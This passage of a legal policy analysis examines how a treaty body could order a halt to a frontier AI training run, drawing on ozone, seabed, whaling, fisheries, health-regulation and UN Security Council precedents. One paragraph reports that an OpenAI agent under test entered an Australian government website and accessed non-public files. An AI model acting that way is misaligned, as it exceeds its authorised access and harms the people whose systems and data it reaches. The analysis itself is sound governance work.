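| Council of Europe convention, Article 16(4) | The party's own assessment | To assess the need for a moratorium | The party decides the outcome | Only if it chooses a measure that needs one |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange of views, incident alerts | No duty to halt | None needed | No |
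| Institute's draft: computing limit | None needed | To prevent runs above 10²⁴ operations | Withdrawal after 12 months' notice | Yes |
| Institute's draft: pause order | Order to pause a run or class of runs | Probably to halt them | Veto by any Council member | Yes, but no specific clause |
| Institute's draft: emergency change | New limit for 30 days | To halt runs above the new limit | Veto of any extension; earlier veto unclear | Yes |

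## Treaty bodies with power to decide

Some treaties already delegate decisions to a body, though on narrower subjects than an AI treaty would cover. Parties to the 1987 *Montreal Protocol*, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten its limits by a vote that binds every party. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, can issue an emergency order requiring a private company to suspend its operations. Governments have voted to tighten the ozone limits repeatedly, but the Council appears never to have issued an emergency order.

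### Adjusting the ozone limits

The Protocol lists controlled substances in annexes and sets a timetable for cutting each one. Under Article 2(9), the parties can make an *adjustment*, which changes the timetable for a substance already on the list. They do it in five steps:

1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs. Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years.
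2. A government proposes an adjustment based on the assessment. The Secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries that qualify under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
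4. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies every party.
5. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date.

*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause that makes decisions on adjustments "binding on all Parties". These decisions need no ratification, and they bind even governments that voted against them, with no right to opt out.

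The change can be as small as one number. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula that caps industrialised countries' use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes. The parties agreed to this on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date it would take effect for all of them. The earliest adjustments took about as long, from their adoption in London on 29 June 1990 to their entry into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

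The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, apparently by consensus each time, so nobody knows whether a large economy would obey after losing a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

Governments have also disagreed over who should be able to block decisions. Under the Protocol's original text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave a few large economies a veto. The 1990 London amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that condition with the separate majorities of developing and other countries. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, as the original Protocol weighted them by consumption, the United States could probably block any decision alone.

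The parties can add a new chemical to the list only by *amendment*, not by adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They used both procedures in Montreal in September 1997. The adjustments took effect six months after the United Nations notified governments of them, while the amendment took effect in November 1999, after enough states had ratified it. The parties also used an amendment to widen the adjustment power itself. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 allows them to adjust the figures for how strongly certain chemicals warm the climate, which the 1987 text did not cover.

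This procedure could not stop a training run with sixty days left. The parties can shorten the six months after an adjustment, but the six months' notice required before the meeting is already too long. The procedure would be better suited to updating triggers. Suppose a treaty defined its trigger as a model completing half of an agreed set of AI research tasks without human help. After a new assessment, the parties could lower that to a third by adjustment, and every party would be obliged to halt at the lower level. Adding a trigger for a different capability would require an amendment. In either case, each state would still need a law that bound its developers. A US court has already refused to enforce some other Montreal Protocol decisions as domestic law.

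### Ordering a seabed miner to stop

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea comes closer to providing for a halt, because its emergency power targets a particular operator. Under Article 162(2)(w), the Council of the International Seabed Authority can issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend or adjust operations. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, recommends such orders under Article 165(2)(k), and the Council must take up its recommendations as a priority. Wolfrum (1995) described this split between the organ that proposes and the organ that makes the final decision as a specific feature of the Authority.

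Regulation 33 of the International Seabed Authority's exploration rules for polymetallic nodules (metal-rich lumps of rock on the seabed) sets out the procedure. A contractor must promptly report any incident that has caused or threatens serious harm. The Secretary-General then alerts the members and takes temporary measures, which last for up to 90 days or until the Council decides what to do, whichever comes first. The Commission determines what is necessary and makes recommendations to the Council, which must take them into account but need not follow them.

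If the contractor doesn't promptly obey an emergency order, the Council must take practical measures to prevent the harm or arrange for others to do so. A contractor must therefore guarantee its financial and technical capacity to comply before it tests its collecting equipment. A similar guarantee from an AI developer might include proof, before the run starts, that an outside body can verify a shutdown.

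The voting rules show how wary states were. The 1982 Convention required a three-fourths majority for an emergency order, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. A 1994 agreement dropped both conditions. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the Council's voting members can now issue an order, unless a majority in any of four member groups opposes it. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement gave U.S. Permanent seat in Council of international seabed authority* presents this "chambered voting" as a way to protect minority interests. One group consists of four of the states that have invested most in seabed mining, so three of them could block an order against a company they sponsor.

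The Council has had little reason to use this power because commercial mining under the Authority has not begun. The Authority has been working on mining rules since 2014 and will not adopt them in 2026, according to an observer quoted in Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

The nearest thing to an emergency order came in November 2023 and was directed at protesters rather than a miner. Greenpeace activists had boarded a ship working for the contractor Nauru Ocean Resources and were stopping it from lowering equipment. The Secretary-General used his temporary powers to call on the protesters to stop interfering and on others to stay 500 metres away. Greenpeace replied the next day that the measures were "void". An Amsterdam court doubted that they were binding. It ordered the activists off the ship but refused to impose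 the 500-metre distance, and the protest continued until 4 December.

In the International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2023), the Secretary-General conceded that his measures were not emergency orders, which only the Council can issue. In the Authority's *Incidents in the NORI-D contract area of the Clarion Clipperton Zone* (2024), he added that he had not meant to impose "orders" on anyone. He still maintained that he had the authority to address Greenpeace, which argued that it was neither a contractor nor a state party. The episode is weak evidence about how a mining company would respond to a Council order, but it suggests that urgent measures achieve little against someone who never accepted the body's authority and whose own courts doubt that the measures are binding.

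A licensed miner is in a much weaker position than Greenpeace was. No state owns the deep seabed, and a contractor may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract allow. An AI developer in California owns or rents its chips and needs no international body's permission to use them. An international AI body could gain similar leverage if states agreed to license large training runs only to developers that accept its orders. Otherwise, its orders would have to go through the developer's government. Seabed mining also relies partly on governments, because a state that sponsors a contractor must help secure its compliance.

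The evidence for an AI trigger would come from similar sources to the evidence on seabed mining. *Charting the Deep* (2025) found that companies had provided or sponsored most of the environmental knowledge about the mining area, and that few truly independent checks existed. The seabed regime also lacks precise triggers. "Serious harm" leaves a lot to the Council's judgement, and the Commission is still developing numerical environmental thresholds. At the July 2026 session, the African states asked for thresholds tied to mandatory responses, including suspension, which would be close to a trigger with an automatic halt, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

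An operator may also be able to leave the system. The United States is not a party to the Convention. In March 2025 the American arm of The Metals Company, whose group includes Nauru Ocean Resources, announced that it would apply to mine under US law. The Authority's Secretary-General called any unilateral mining a violation of international law, but a Council order suspending work under the Authority's contract would not cancel an American permit. AI developers could move even more easily, because they need suitable data centres rather than a specific area of seabed.

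### When a body exceeds its powers

An international body has only the powers that its treaty gives it, expressly or by implication. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but held that the legal question fell outside its field because those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful. On the same day the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.

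An AI body with a mandate to test models could announce that one of them can automate AI research, but it could not order a halt unless its treaty gave it that power. A government might argue that the power is implied because testing is pointless without it, but a court would probably want better evidence that states had agreed to something so intrusive.

A treaty body is usually the first to judge whether it has exceeded its powers. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that each UN organ must, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction. It also presumed that action that seems appropriate to the UN's purposes is within its powers. International law has no general court to which every dissatisfied state can appeal.

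Even when a court gives an answer, it may take too long. In 1959 the new UN shipping organisation left Liberia and Panama off its Maritime Safety Committee, although its convention reserved seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that the committee was improperly constituted, and the organisation replaced it in 1961. That two-year delay was tolerable for a committee, but an AI training run would finish long before a similar process ended.

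The seabed regime has its own court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Under Article 189 of the Convention, the Chamber can hear claims that the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its powers, and claims for damages. It may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or declare the Authority's rules invalid.

It received its first contentious cases in June 2026. The Authority was investigating whether contractors had broken their obligations, and had asked Tonga Offshore Mining whether it was contributing to the appropriation of seabed resources outside the Convention's framework. The company sued on 5 June, complaining that the Authority had not explained the basis of the inquiry or the procedure. It also asked for *provisional measures*, which are binding orders that apply until a court decides the case.

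The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled on 18 July, 43 days after the company filed. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and explain its procedure and questions. The Chamber did not grant the company's request to suspend the inquiry, and the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026) confirmed that the inquiry would continue.

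The company had gained some delay before the ruling. On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid anything that might hinder a later order, and the Authority told him that its Commission had been advised to suspend work on the company's requests for clarification. An AI developer that won a similar pause on day 24 of the sixty-day case could keep training until day 43 unless the treaty kept the halt in force during the lawsuit.

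The Chamber also treated due process as separate from discretion. A developer could therefore challenge how an AI body reached its finding even if no court could reconsider what the tests showed. The Chamber reasoned that a company that loses its chance to take part in a decision cannot ordinarily get it back. A careful AI body would give the developer its test results at once and hear its response within a few days.

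Lawyers disagree about whether a state may refuse to comply while the body's powers are in dispute. On one view, an act outside a body's powers is void from the start, so states need not comply with it. On the other, states should treat the act as valid until someone with authority sets it aside, because otherwise every reluctant government would claim that the body had exceeded its powers. Refusing is risky even on the first view, because if the act later proves to have been valid, the state will have been in breach all along.

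The second rule is better for a halt, and the treaty should state expressly that the order applies while it is being disputed. Otherwise the United States could dispute the order for sixty days and lose only after the model was finished. A developer can resume a paused run from saved weights, and the treaty could provide compensation if the halt proved unlawful, but it is much harder to take back what a developer has learned from a completed model.

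### Consent given in advance

A treaty body with power to make binding decisions raises a problem of consent even when it stays within its limits. A legislature may approve a treaty and find ten years later that foreign governments have voted to impose a duty it would have rejected. Curtis Bradley and Judith Kelley argue in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) that a state loses more control to a body that makes binding rules than to one that gives advice, and that the loss grows with the body's independence and with how hard it is to take the power back.

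In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), Oona Hathaway replied to this kind of worry that critics overstate the drawbacks of delegation, because states choose to delegate and do so to get things they cannot achieve alone. Andrew Guzman went further in *Against Consent* (2012) and questioned whether consent deserves so much weight. If every state must agree to every rule, one state can block a change that would leave states as a whole much better off.

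Hathaway's argument works well for ozone, because a legislator who read the Protocol could see which chemicals it covered and that a later vote might bring the deadlines forward. The argument gets weaker as the power gets vaguer. If the US Senate approved a treaty that named automated AI research as a trigger and described the test for it, it would be fair to say that the United States had consented to the resulting halt. That claim would be much less convincing if the treaty let a board stop any run it considered dangerous. Guzman's argument is a good reason to want majority voting, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to be in the minority.

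Governments accepted the treaty bodies' powers over ozone and the seabed partly because those powers were narrow. For ozone, it also helped that governments could expect an expert assessment before any vote on limits. Governments negotiating over AI still lack agreed tests for AI capabilities.

The London meeting of 1990 that changed the voting rule also helped the Protocol succeed by creating a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Apart from the treaty's design, it helped that industry was already developing substitutes, which made each new limit easier to accept, whereas a developer told to halt its best AI model has no obvious substitute for it.

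Losses would also be harder to share under an AI treaty. An ozone limit applies to everyone who makes or uses the chemical, while an order to stop one training run puts the whole loss on one developer and helps its competitors. Halting every comparable run would be fairer to that developer, but most states have no such runs and would lose little by voting for the halt. One solution is to let the states with most to lose block a decision together, as the seabed Council's chambers do. The risk in an AI treaty is that those states might also use this power to protect their own developers.

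## Opt-out periods and withdrawal

Some treaties let each state protect itself after the vote, instead of giving the most affected states a joint veto. A body decides by majority, and any party can avoid being bound by objecting within a fixed time, called the *opt-out period*. A party that does not object is bound, a rule known as *tacit acceptance*.

### How silence binds a state

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting and containing outbreaks, work this way. South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, and a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025), describe how the latest changes took effect:

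1. WHO members adopted the amendments in June 2024.
2. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, which started the clock.
3. Each government had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or to make reservations to some of them.
4. On 19 September 2025 the amendments became binding on every party that had stayed silent.

The United States sent its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. It did not have to give reasons, but it did so in a joint statement on the website of HHS, the US health department. It complained of vague wording and of undue WHO influence on American health policy. It added that, without the rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO.

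*Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from December 2025 or later, lists 184 of the 197 parties as bound by the full set of amendments. Nine more, including the United States, Brazil and Italy, follow a version without the 2024 changes. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia follow an even older version because they rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the opt-out period from eighteen months to ten. If an AI treaty let parties reject changes to its triggers in the same way, the same test result could require a halt in France but not in the United States.

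Some governments object only to gain time. Germany temporarily rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, and its constitution requires legislation before such amendments can bind the country, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. A government in that position could not accept a new AI trigger simply by not objecting, unless its parliament had approved the arrangement in advance.

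The procedure is still fast by the standards of treaty law. More than 180 states took on new duties about fifteen months after the vote, most of them without taking any action. By contrast, the WHO's 2025 Pandemic Agreement needs ratifications before it can enter into force, as South Centre notes.

Governments can opt out of changes to the health rules, but not out of the WHO Director-General's finding that an emergency exists. They probably accept this because the finding leads only to recommendations, which the British statement describes as non-binding. Governments would find it much harder to accept an AI trigger finding that required a halt if they could not opt out of it.

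### Making objections costly

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets states depart from its standards, but other states may then refuse to recognise their aircraft and crew certificates if these fall below the minimum standards. ICAO's Council adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapproves. Under Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, a single state can then notify ICAO that its own rules differ. It need only find compliance impracticable or consider a different rule necessary, and it has 60 days to give notice when ICAO amends a standard. Over the high seas, however, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions.

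An AI treaty could impose a similar penalty for opting out by letting parties close their markets to models from a state that had done so. This would hurt a developer that expected to sell in Europe, though perhaps less than losing its best model would.

Most older fisheries treaties let a party object without giving reasons. In 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization gave the European Union 3,400 tonnes of a 27,000-tonne catch limit on Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler in international waters. The organisation has since rewritten its convention so that a party that objects must give reasons and may face a review panel.

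The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation had such limits from its start in 2012. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) describes the procedure. A member has 60 days to object on the ground that a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, or that the decision conflicts with the organisation's convention or the law of the sea. The member must at the same time adopt alternative measures "equivalent in effect" to the decision. A review panel then has 45 days to judge the grounds and the alternative. Until it does, the disputed part of the decision does not bind the objector, but the panel's findings can make that part, or a modified substitute, binding.

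Russia brought the first case in April 2013, after the organisation set a limit of 360,000 tonnes for jack mackerel and gave Russia none of it. The panel held its hearing on 1 July and issued its findings four days later, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings under South Pacific Ocean* (2013). It agreed that the decision discriminated against Russia, but recommended that Russian ships fish only if the other fleets seemed unlikely to use up the limit, and stop when the total catch reached it. Russia accepted the recommendation. The reported catch that year was 353,123 tonnes, and Russia received its own quota in 2014.

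Ecuador objected to its share in 2018 and lost on every point. The panel found no discrimination and no conflict with the law, and held that Ecuador's proposed alternative was not equivalent. The two cases suggest that a panel can tell a real grievance from a wish for a larger quota.

A third case, in 2023, raises a problem that an AI treaty would also face. The members voted 13 to 3 to give Chile a larger share of the catch. Only six members had a significant catch, and three of them (China, Peru and Russia) voted against. The other ten all voted in favour. Russia and China objected, although China later withdrew its objection.

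The panel allowed the organisation wide discretion over shares but found that its procedure had discriminated against Russia. The members had fixed the shares for ten years after five days of talks, and had not explained why every reduced share should fall by the same percentage. The panel let Russia catch 15 per cent more than its previous year's quota, rather than the 20 per cent Russia had claimed, and held it to the overall limit. An AI body would have to decide within days, so it would be open to the same complaint of haste, though publishing its reasons with each finding would be a partial defence.

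### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Any party could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days, for any reason or none. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium, so the moratorium does not bind it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, sets its own quotas, and catches several hundred minke whales in a typical year.

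Iceland voted against the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) moratorium on commercial whaling, but its parliament narrowly decided against filing a formal objection. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. The IWC accepted its return by a single vote, and several members refused to recognise the reservation. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The reservation had in effect restored an opt-out that expired almost twenty years earlier, so a halt treaty should bar states from leaving and rejoining on better terms.

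Japan gave up its objection in 1986, after the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights in American waters. It then issued permits under the research exemption, and its ships used them to kill whales for nearly three decades. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke its permits for the Antarctic programme and issue no more for that programme.

Japan cancelled the next season's Antarctic catch. In late 2015 it began a new research programme there, with a lower target of 333 minke whales a year. The order had ended only the earlier programme, so the new one was not automatically a breach. In October 2015, Japan had narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over living marine resources, which made a second lawsuit much harder.

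In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 26 December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

The three states that most wanted to hunt whales commercially all found lawful ways out of the moratorium, but it still achieved a good deal. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 while keeping its objection. Japan ended its Antarctic hunt when it left the International Whaling Commission, and now whales only in its own waters. Norway's catch does little to weaken the protection of whales elsewhere.

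Opt-outs would weaken a halt to AI training more than they weakened limits on whaling. If the danger comes from the first model that can automate AI research, a halt that binds every state except the one where that model is being trained protects nobody for long. The other states may also restart their own training runs when they see a competitor continue. The whaling record is therefore better evidence that the most affected states tend to opt out than that a halt could survive if they did.

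### Timing an objection against a sixty-day run

An opt-out period delays the duty even for a state that never objects. Under the whaling convention's rule, a finding on day 0 would not bind the United States until day 90, a month after the developer had finished the run. An objection from any party would delay the finding's effect on all parties by another 90 days.

AI capabilities would also grow during the wait. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, and the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of AI task length at about four months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. Growth over a window of *d* months is then:

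2^(*d*/4)

If the trend holds, the length of tasks the best models can do would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a three-month window and about 5.7 in a ten-month window. If they could do eight-hour tasks when the window opened, they could do tasks of roughly 13 hours after three months and 45 hours after ten. The calculation describes the field as a whole, not the single model in training, but it indicates how far competitors might get while governments consider whether to object.

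| Arrangement | Time to object | Grounds | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | 10 months | None needed to reject | The earlier version continues to apply |
| Aviation standards | 60 days for amended standards | Compliance impracticable, or a different rule considered necessary | The state follows its own rule, but others may refuse its certificates |
| Whaling limits | 90 days, with extensions | None needed | The limit does not bind the objector |
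| South Pacific fisheries | 60 days | Discrimination or conflict with the law | The disputed part does not bind until a panel reports |
| Ozone adjustments | None | None | No objection possible |

As with disputes over a body's powers, the simplest fix is to let the halt take effect first and hear objections later. That doesn't help if an objection automatically lifts the halt, because the United States could object on day 1 and the developer could resume on day 2. The 30-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft would at least keep the halt in place for a set time, unless it was vetoed early. A treaty could instead provide: "A halt takes effect on notification. A Party may object within ten days, and the halt continues until the Review Panel rules."

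Suppose the halt begins on day 0, the United States objects on day 10, and the panel takes the 45 days that the South Pacific convention allows, ruling on day 55. If the United States wins, the developer resumes with sixty days of training left and finishes on day 115. A mistaken finding would delay the developer by about eight weeks, and its competitors could gain ground in that time.

The panel would have to be set up before any objection is made. In 2023, appointing the South Pacific panel took 37 days from Russia's objection. Across the three cases, panels reported 69 to 82 days after the objection, which would be too late to stop a sixty-day run that was allowed to continue in the meantime.

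Limiting the grounds for objection would reduce the number of objections but not eliminate them. The two South Pacific grounds adapt fairly well to AI. A government could object that the body had halted an American training run and ignored a comparable Chinese one, or that it had acted on a capability the treaty doesn't list. It could not object merely because a halt would be expensive.

The requirement of an equivalent alternative is harder to adapt to AI. In fisheries, states can compare an alternative with the original measure in tonnes of fish. The United States might offer to let the training run finish in a sealed data centre under foreign inspection, but if the finished model is itself the danger, as Scher and colleagues argue, only stopping the run would be equivalent.

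Removing the opt-out, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments, creates the strongest duty and the shortest delay. This seems easier to defend for a trigger finding than for a new rule, because a finding applies a trigger that the parties accepted when they joined, whereas the health amendments and the whaling moratorium changed what states had agreed to. A sensible treaty might allow opt-outs when its members add a trigger, but not when the body finds that a model has reached an existing one. A state that could not accept a finding would then have to leave the treaty.

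### Leaving the treaty

Withdrawal ends a state's future duties under a treaty, but the state is still bound during the notice period. A long notice period therefore strengthens a halt, unlike a long opt-out period, which weakens it. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws also remains responsible for its earlier breaches.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain the events, but no one has to approve its reasons.

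North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many parties, including the United States, have never recognised the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could prevent this by providing that a suspended notice lapses and that a new one restarts the full notice period. Such a clause could do much less about a government that had decided to go ahead whether or not the other parties considered its withdrawal valid.

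Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months' notice of withdrawal for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. Parties that saw an outsider building one could therefore leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in an earlier survey of 86 agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

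Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without a withdrawal clause generally gives no right to leave, unless the parties intended one or the treaty's nature implies one. A state might still invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but Article 62 sets strict conditions for doing so. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the parties might meet them.

In the sixty-day case, the state that wants to leave is the leader, not a party worried about an outsider. If the United States gave four months' notice on day 0, it would have to halt until about day 120. The developer could then resume from saved weights and finish around day 180. The other parties would have four months to negotiate or impose sanctions, but on the existing trend, task length would double once in that time, unless the halt had slowed the field. The twelve months' notice and chip shutdown in Scher and colleagues'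 draft would give the other parties more time and make leaving less useful.

A right to withdraw probably helps win participation, because a government may sign a treaty it can leave but refuse one it can't, especially since its view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke argues that too little respect for sovereignty also makes a violation more likely. That is plausible, since a government with no lawful exit may cheat instead. Secret training would be worse than an announced withdrawal, which would give others some warning.

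But participation is less useful if states leave when the treaty first requires something difficult. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States decided that missile defence mattered more and left on six months' notice. It seems fair to read this either as thirty years of restraint that a permanent treaty might never have secured, or as proof that the duty lasted only while both sides found it convenient. The second reading is more worrying for AI, because a state might want to leave for the few months in which a training run would give it a decisive lead.

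The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made withdrawal less attractive. No party could end its duties before the close of 1936, withdrawal required two years' notice, and one party's notice ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on warships expired two years later. A similar rule would prevent a party that left from gaining a head start over rivals who were still bound, but it would also let one government end the halt for every party. That may matter less for a treaty that depends mainly on the United States and China, since neither would be likely to keep its developers idle for long after the other had left.

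## Security Council decisions under Chapter VII

Under *Chapter VII* of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose measures on all 193 UN members. This includes almost any state that opts out of an AI treaty, leaves it or never joins, because such a state is almost certainly still a UN member, and the Charter has no opt-out period or withdrawal clause. No other existing body could plausibly order a halt without a new treaty. But any of five states, including the two leading AI powers, can veto a Security Council order.

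### How a threat becomes a duty

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, an order to halt a training run would take five steps:

1. The Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It does so on behalf of all members, who gave it primary responsibility for peace and security in Article 24.
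2. It chooses measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications.
3. At least nine members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against (Article 27).
4. The members carry out the decision (Article 25). The Council can require action from all of them or only from some (Article 48).
5. If the decision conflicts with a member's obligations under another treaty, the Charter obligation prevails (Article 103).

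Finding a threat does not by itself oblige anyone to act, because Article 39 also lets the Council respond with a recommendation.

The Council's voting rule requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under a related paragraph on regional arrangements. The United States could therefore veto a Chapter VII order against an American developer. It could also let the order pass by abstaining, since in practice an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto.

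Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring a dangerous situation to the Council. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so the United States could not keep a trigger finding off the agenda if nine members wanted to discuss it. The United States also could not insist that a data centre in Texas is a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which generally keeps the UN out of such matters, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

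Article 103 would matter most for trade. If the Council banned the sale of AI chips to a state, a supplier's government could not cite a free-trade agreement to justify letting sales continue. The US president can in some cases use the United Nations Participation Act to apply a Council measure to companies. European courts have at times annulled laws that carry out Council sanctions.

### Telling an order from an appeal

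Council resolutions mix orders with requests, sometimes in the same paragraph. The leading test for telling them apart comes from the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia (1971).

The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in 1966 but lacked the power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Council. In resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings inconsistent with that declaration. Some argued that "calls upon" was only an appeal. Some also argued that Article 25 applies only to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which would have made resolution 276 non-binding, whatever its wording.

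The Court rejected both arguments. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without limiting them to enforcement, and it stands outside Chapter VII, directly after the article on the Council's general responsibility. Article 25 would also be superfluous if it covered only enforcement, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those decisions binding. The Court said that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and any other circumstances that help show its legal consequences. The Council had recalled Article 25 in an earlier resolution on Namibia, and the Court concluded that members had to comply, including those that had voted against.

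The United Kingdom disagreed, maintaining that the Council can generally bind members only after it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

If the Council "calls upon" the United States to pause the sixty-day run, cites no article, and votes after a debate in which several members describe the text as an appeal, the resolution would almost certainly be a recommendation. If the text reads "acting under Chapter VII, decides that the United States shall halt", there is little room to dispute that it is binding. A resolution that says "calls upon" but also mentions Article 25 is harder to classify. Delegates' statements before the vote could then determine whether it is binding, so a government that does not want to be bound should state its reading for the record.

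### Whether training can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has come to apply the term well beyond military threats. At a summit in January 1992, its members declared that instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields could threaten peace and security. In September 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to the peace in resolution 2177, which about 130 states co-sponsored.

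Resolution 2177 gives only limited support to the case for including AI. The outbreak had already killed more than 2,000 people, and the worst-affected governments wanted the Council's help. The resolution called on states to lift travel restrictions and urged them to send medical help, but it did not order them to act or invoke Chapter VII. It shows that the Council can find a threat in something other than a conflict, but not that the Council will then impose duties.

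A finding that a model can automate AI research is also a prediction about danger, and the training run itself may have harmed nobody. The Council has acted on risk in other cases, however. It has treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat before anyone used them, and it ordered Iran to suspend even research on uranium enrichment.

AI systems under test have also begun to cause security incidents across borders. In September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The same day, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat that "does not respect the borders we defend".

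The Council could probably find a threat to the peace without exceeding its powers. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held that such a finding is a political judgement, but that the Council must make it within the Charter's purposes and principles. Preventing a loss of control over AI fits those purposes reasonably well. A technical body's finding would give members better grounds for their votes, but only the Council could decide whether there was a threat.

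### General rules for every state

An order about one training run would be a fairly ordinary use of Chapter VII. A rule requiring every state to license or ban certain training would be more controversial, because the Council would be legislating for all states, as it has done at least twice before.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and it set no end date for these duties. Many of them came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified at the time, so the Council gave all members obligations that most had not accepted by treaty. Resolution 1540 (2004), also adopted unanimously, required every state to adopt and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

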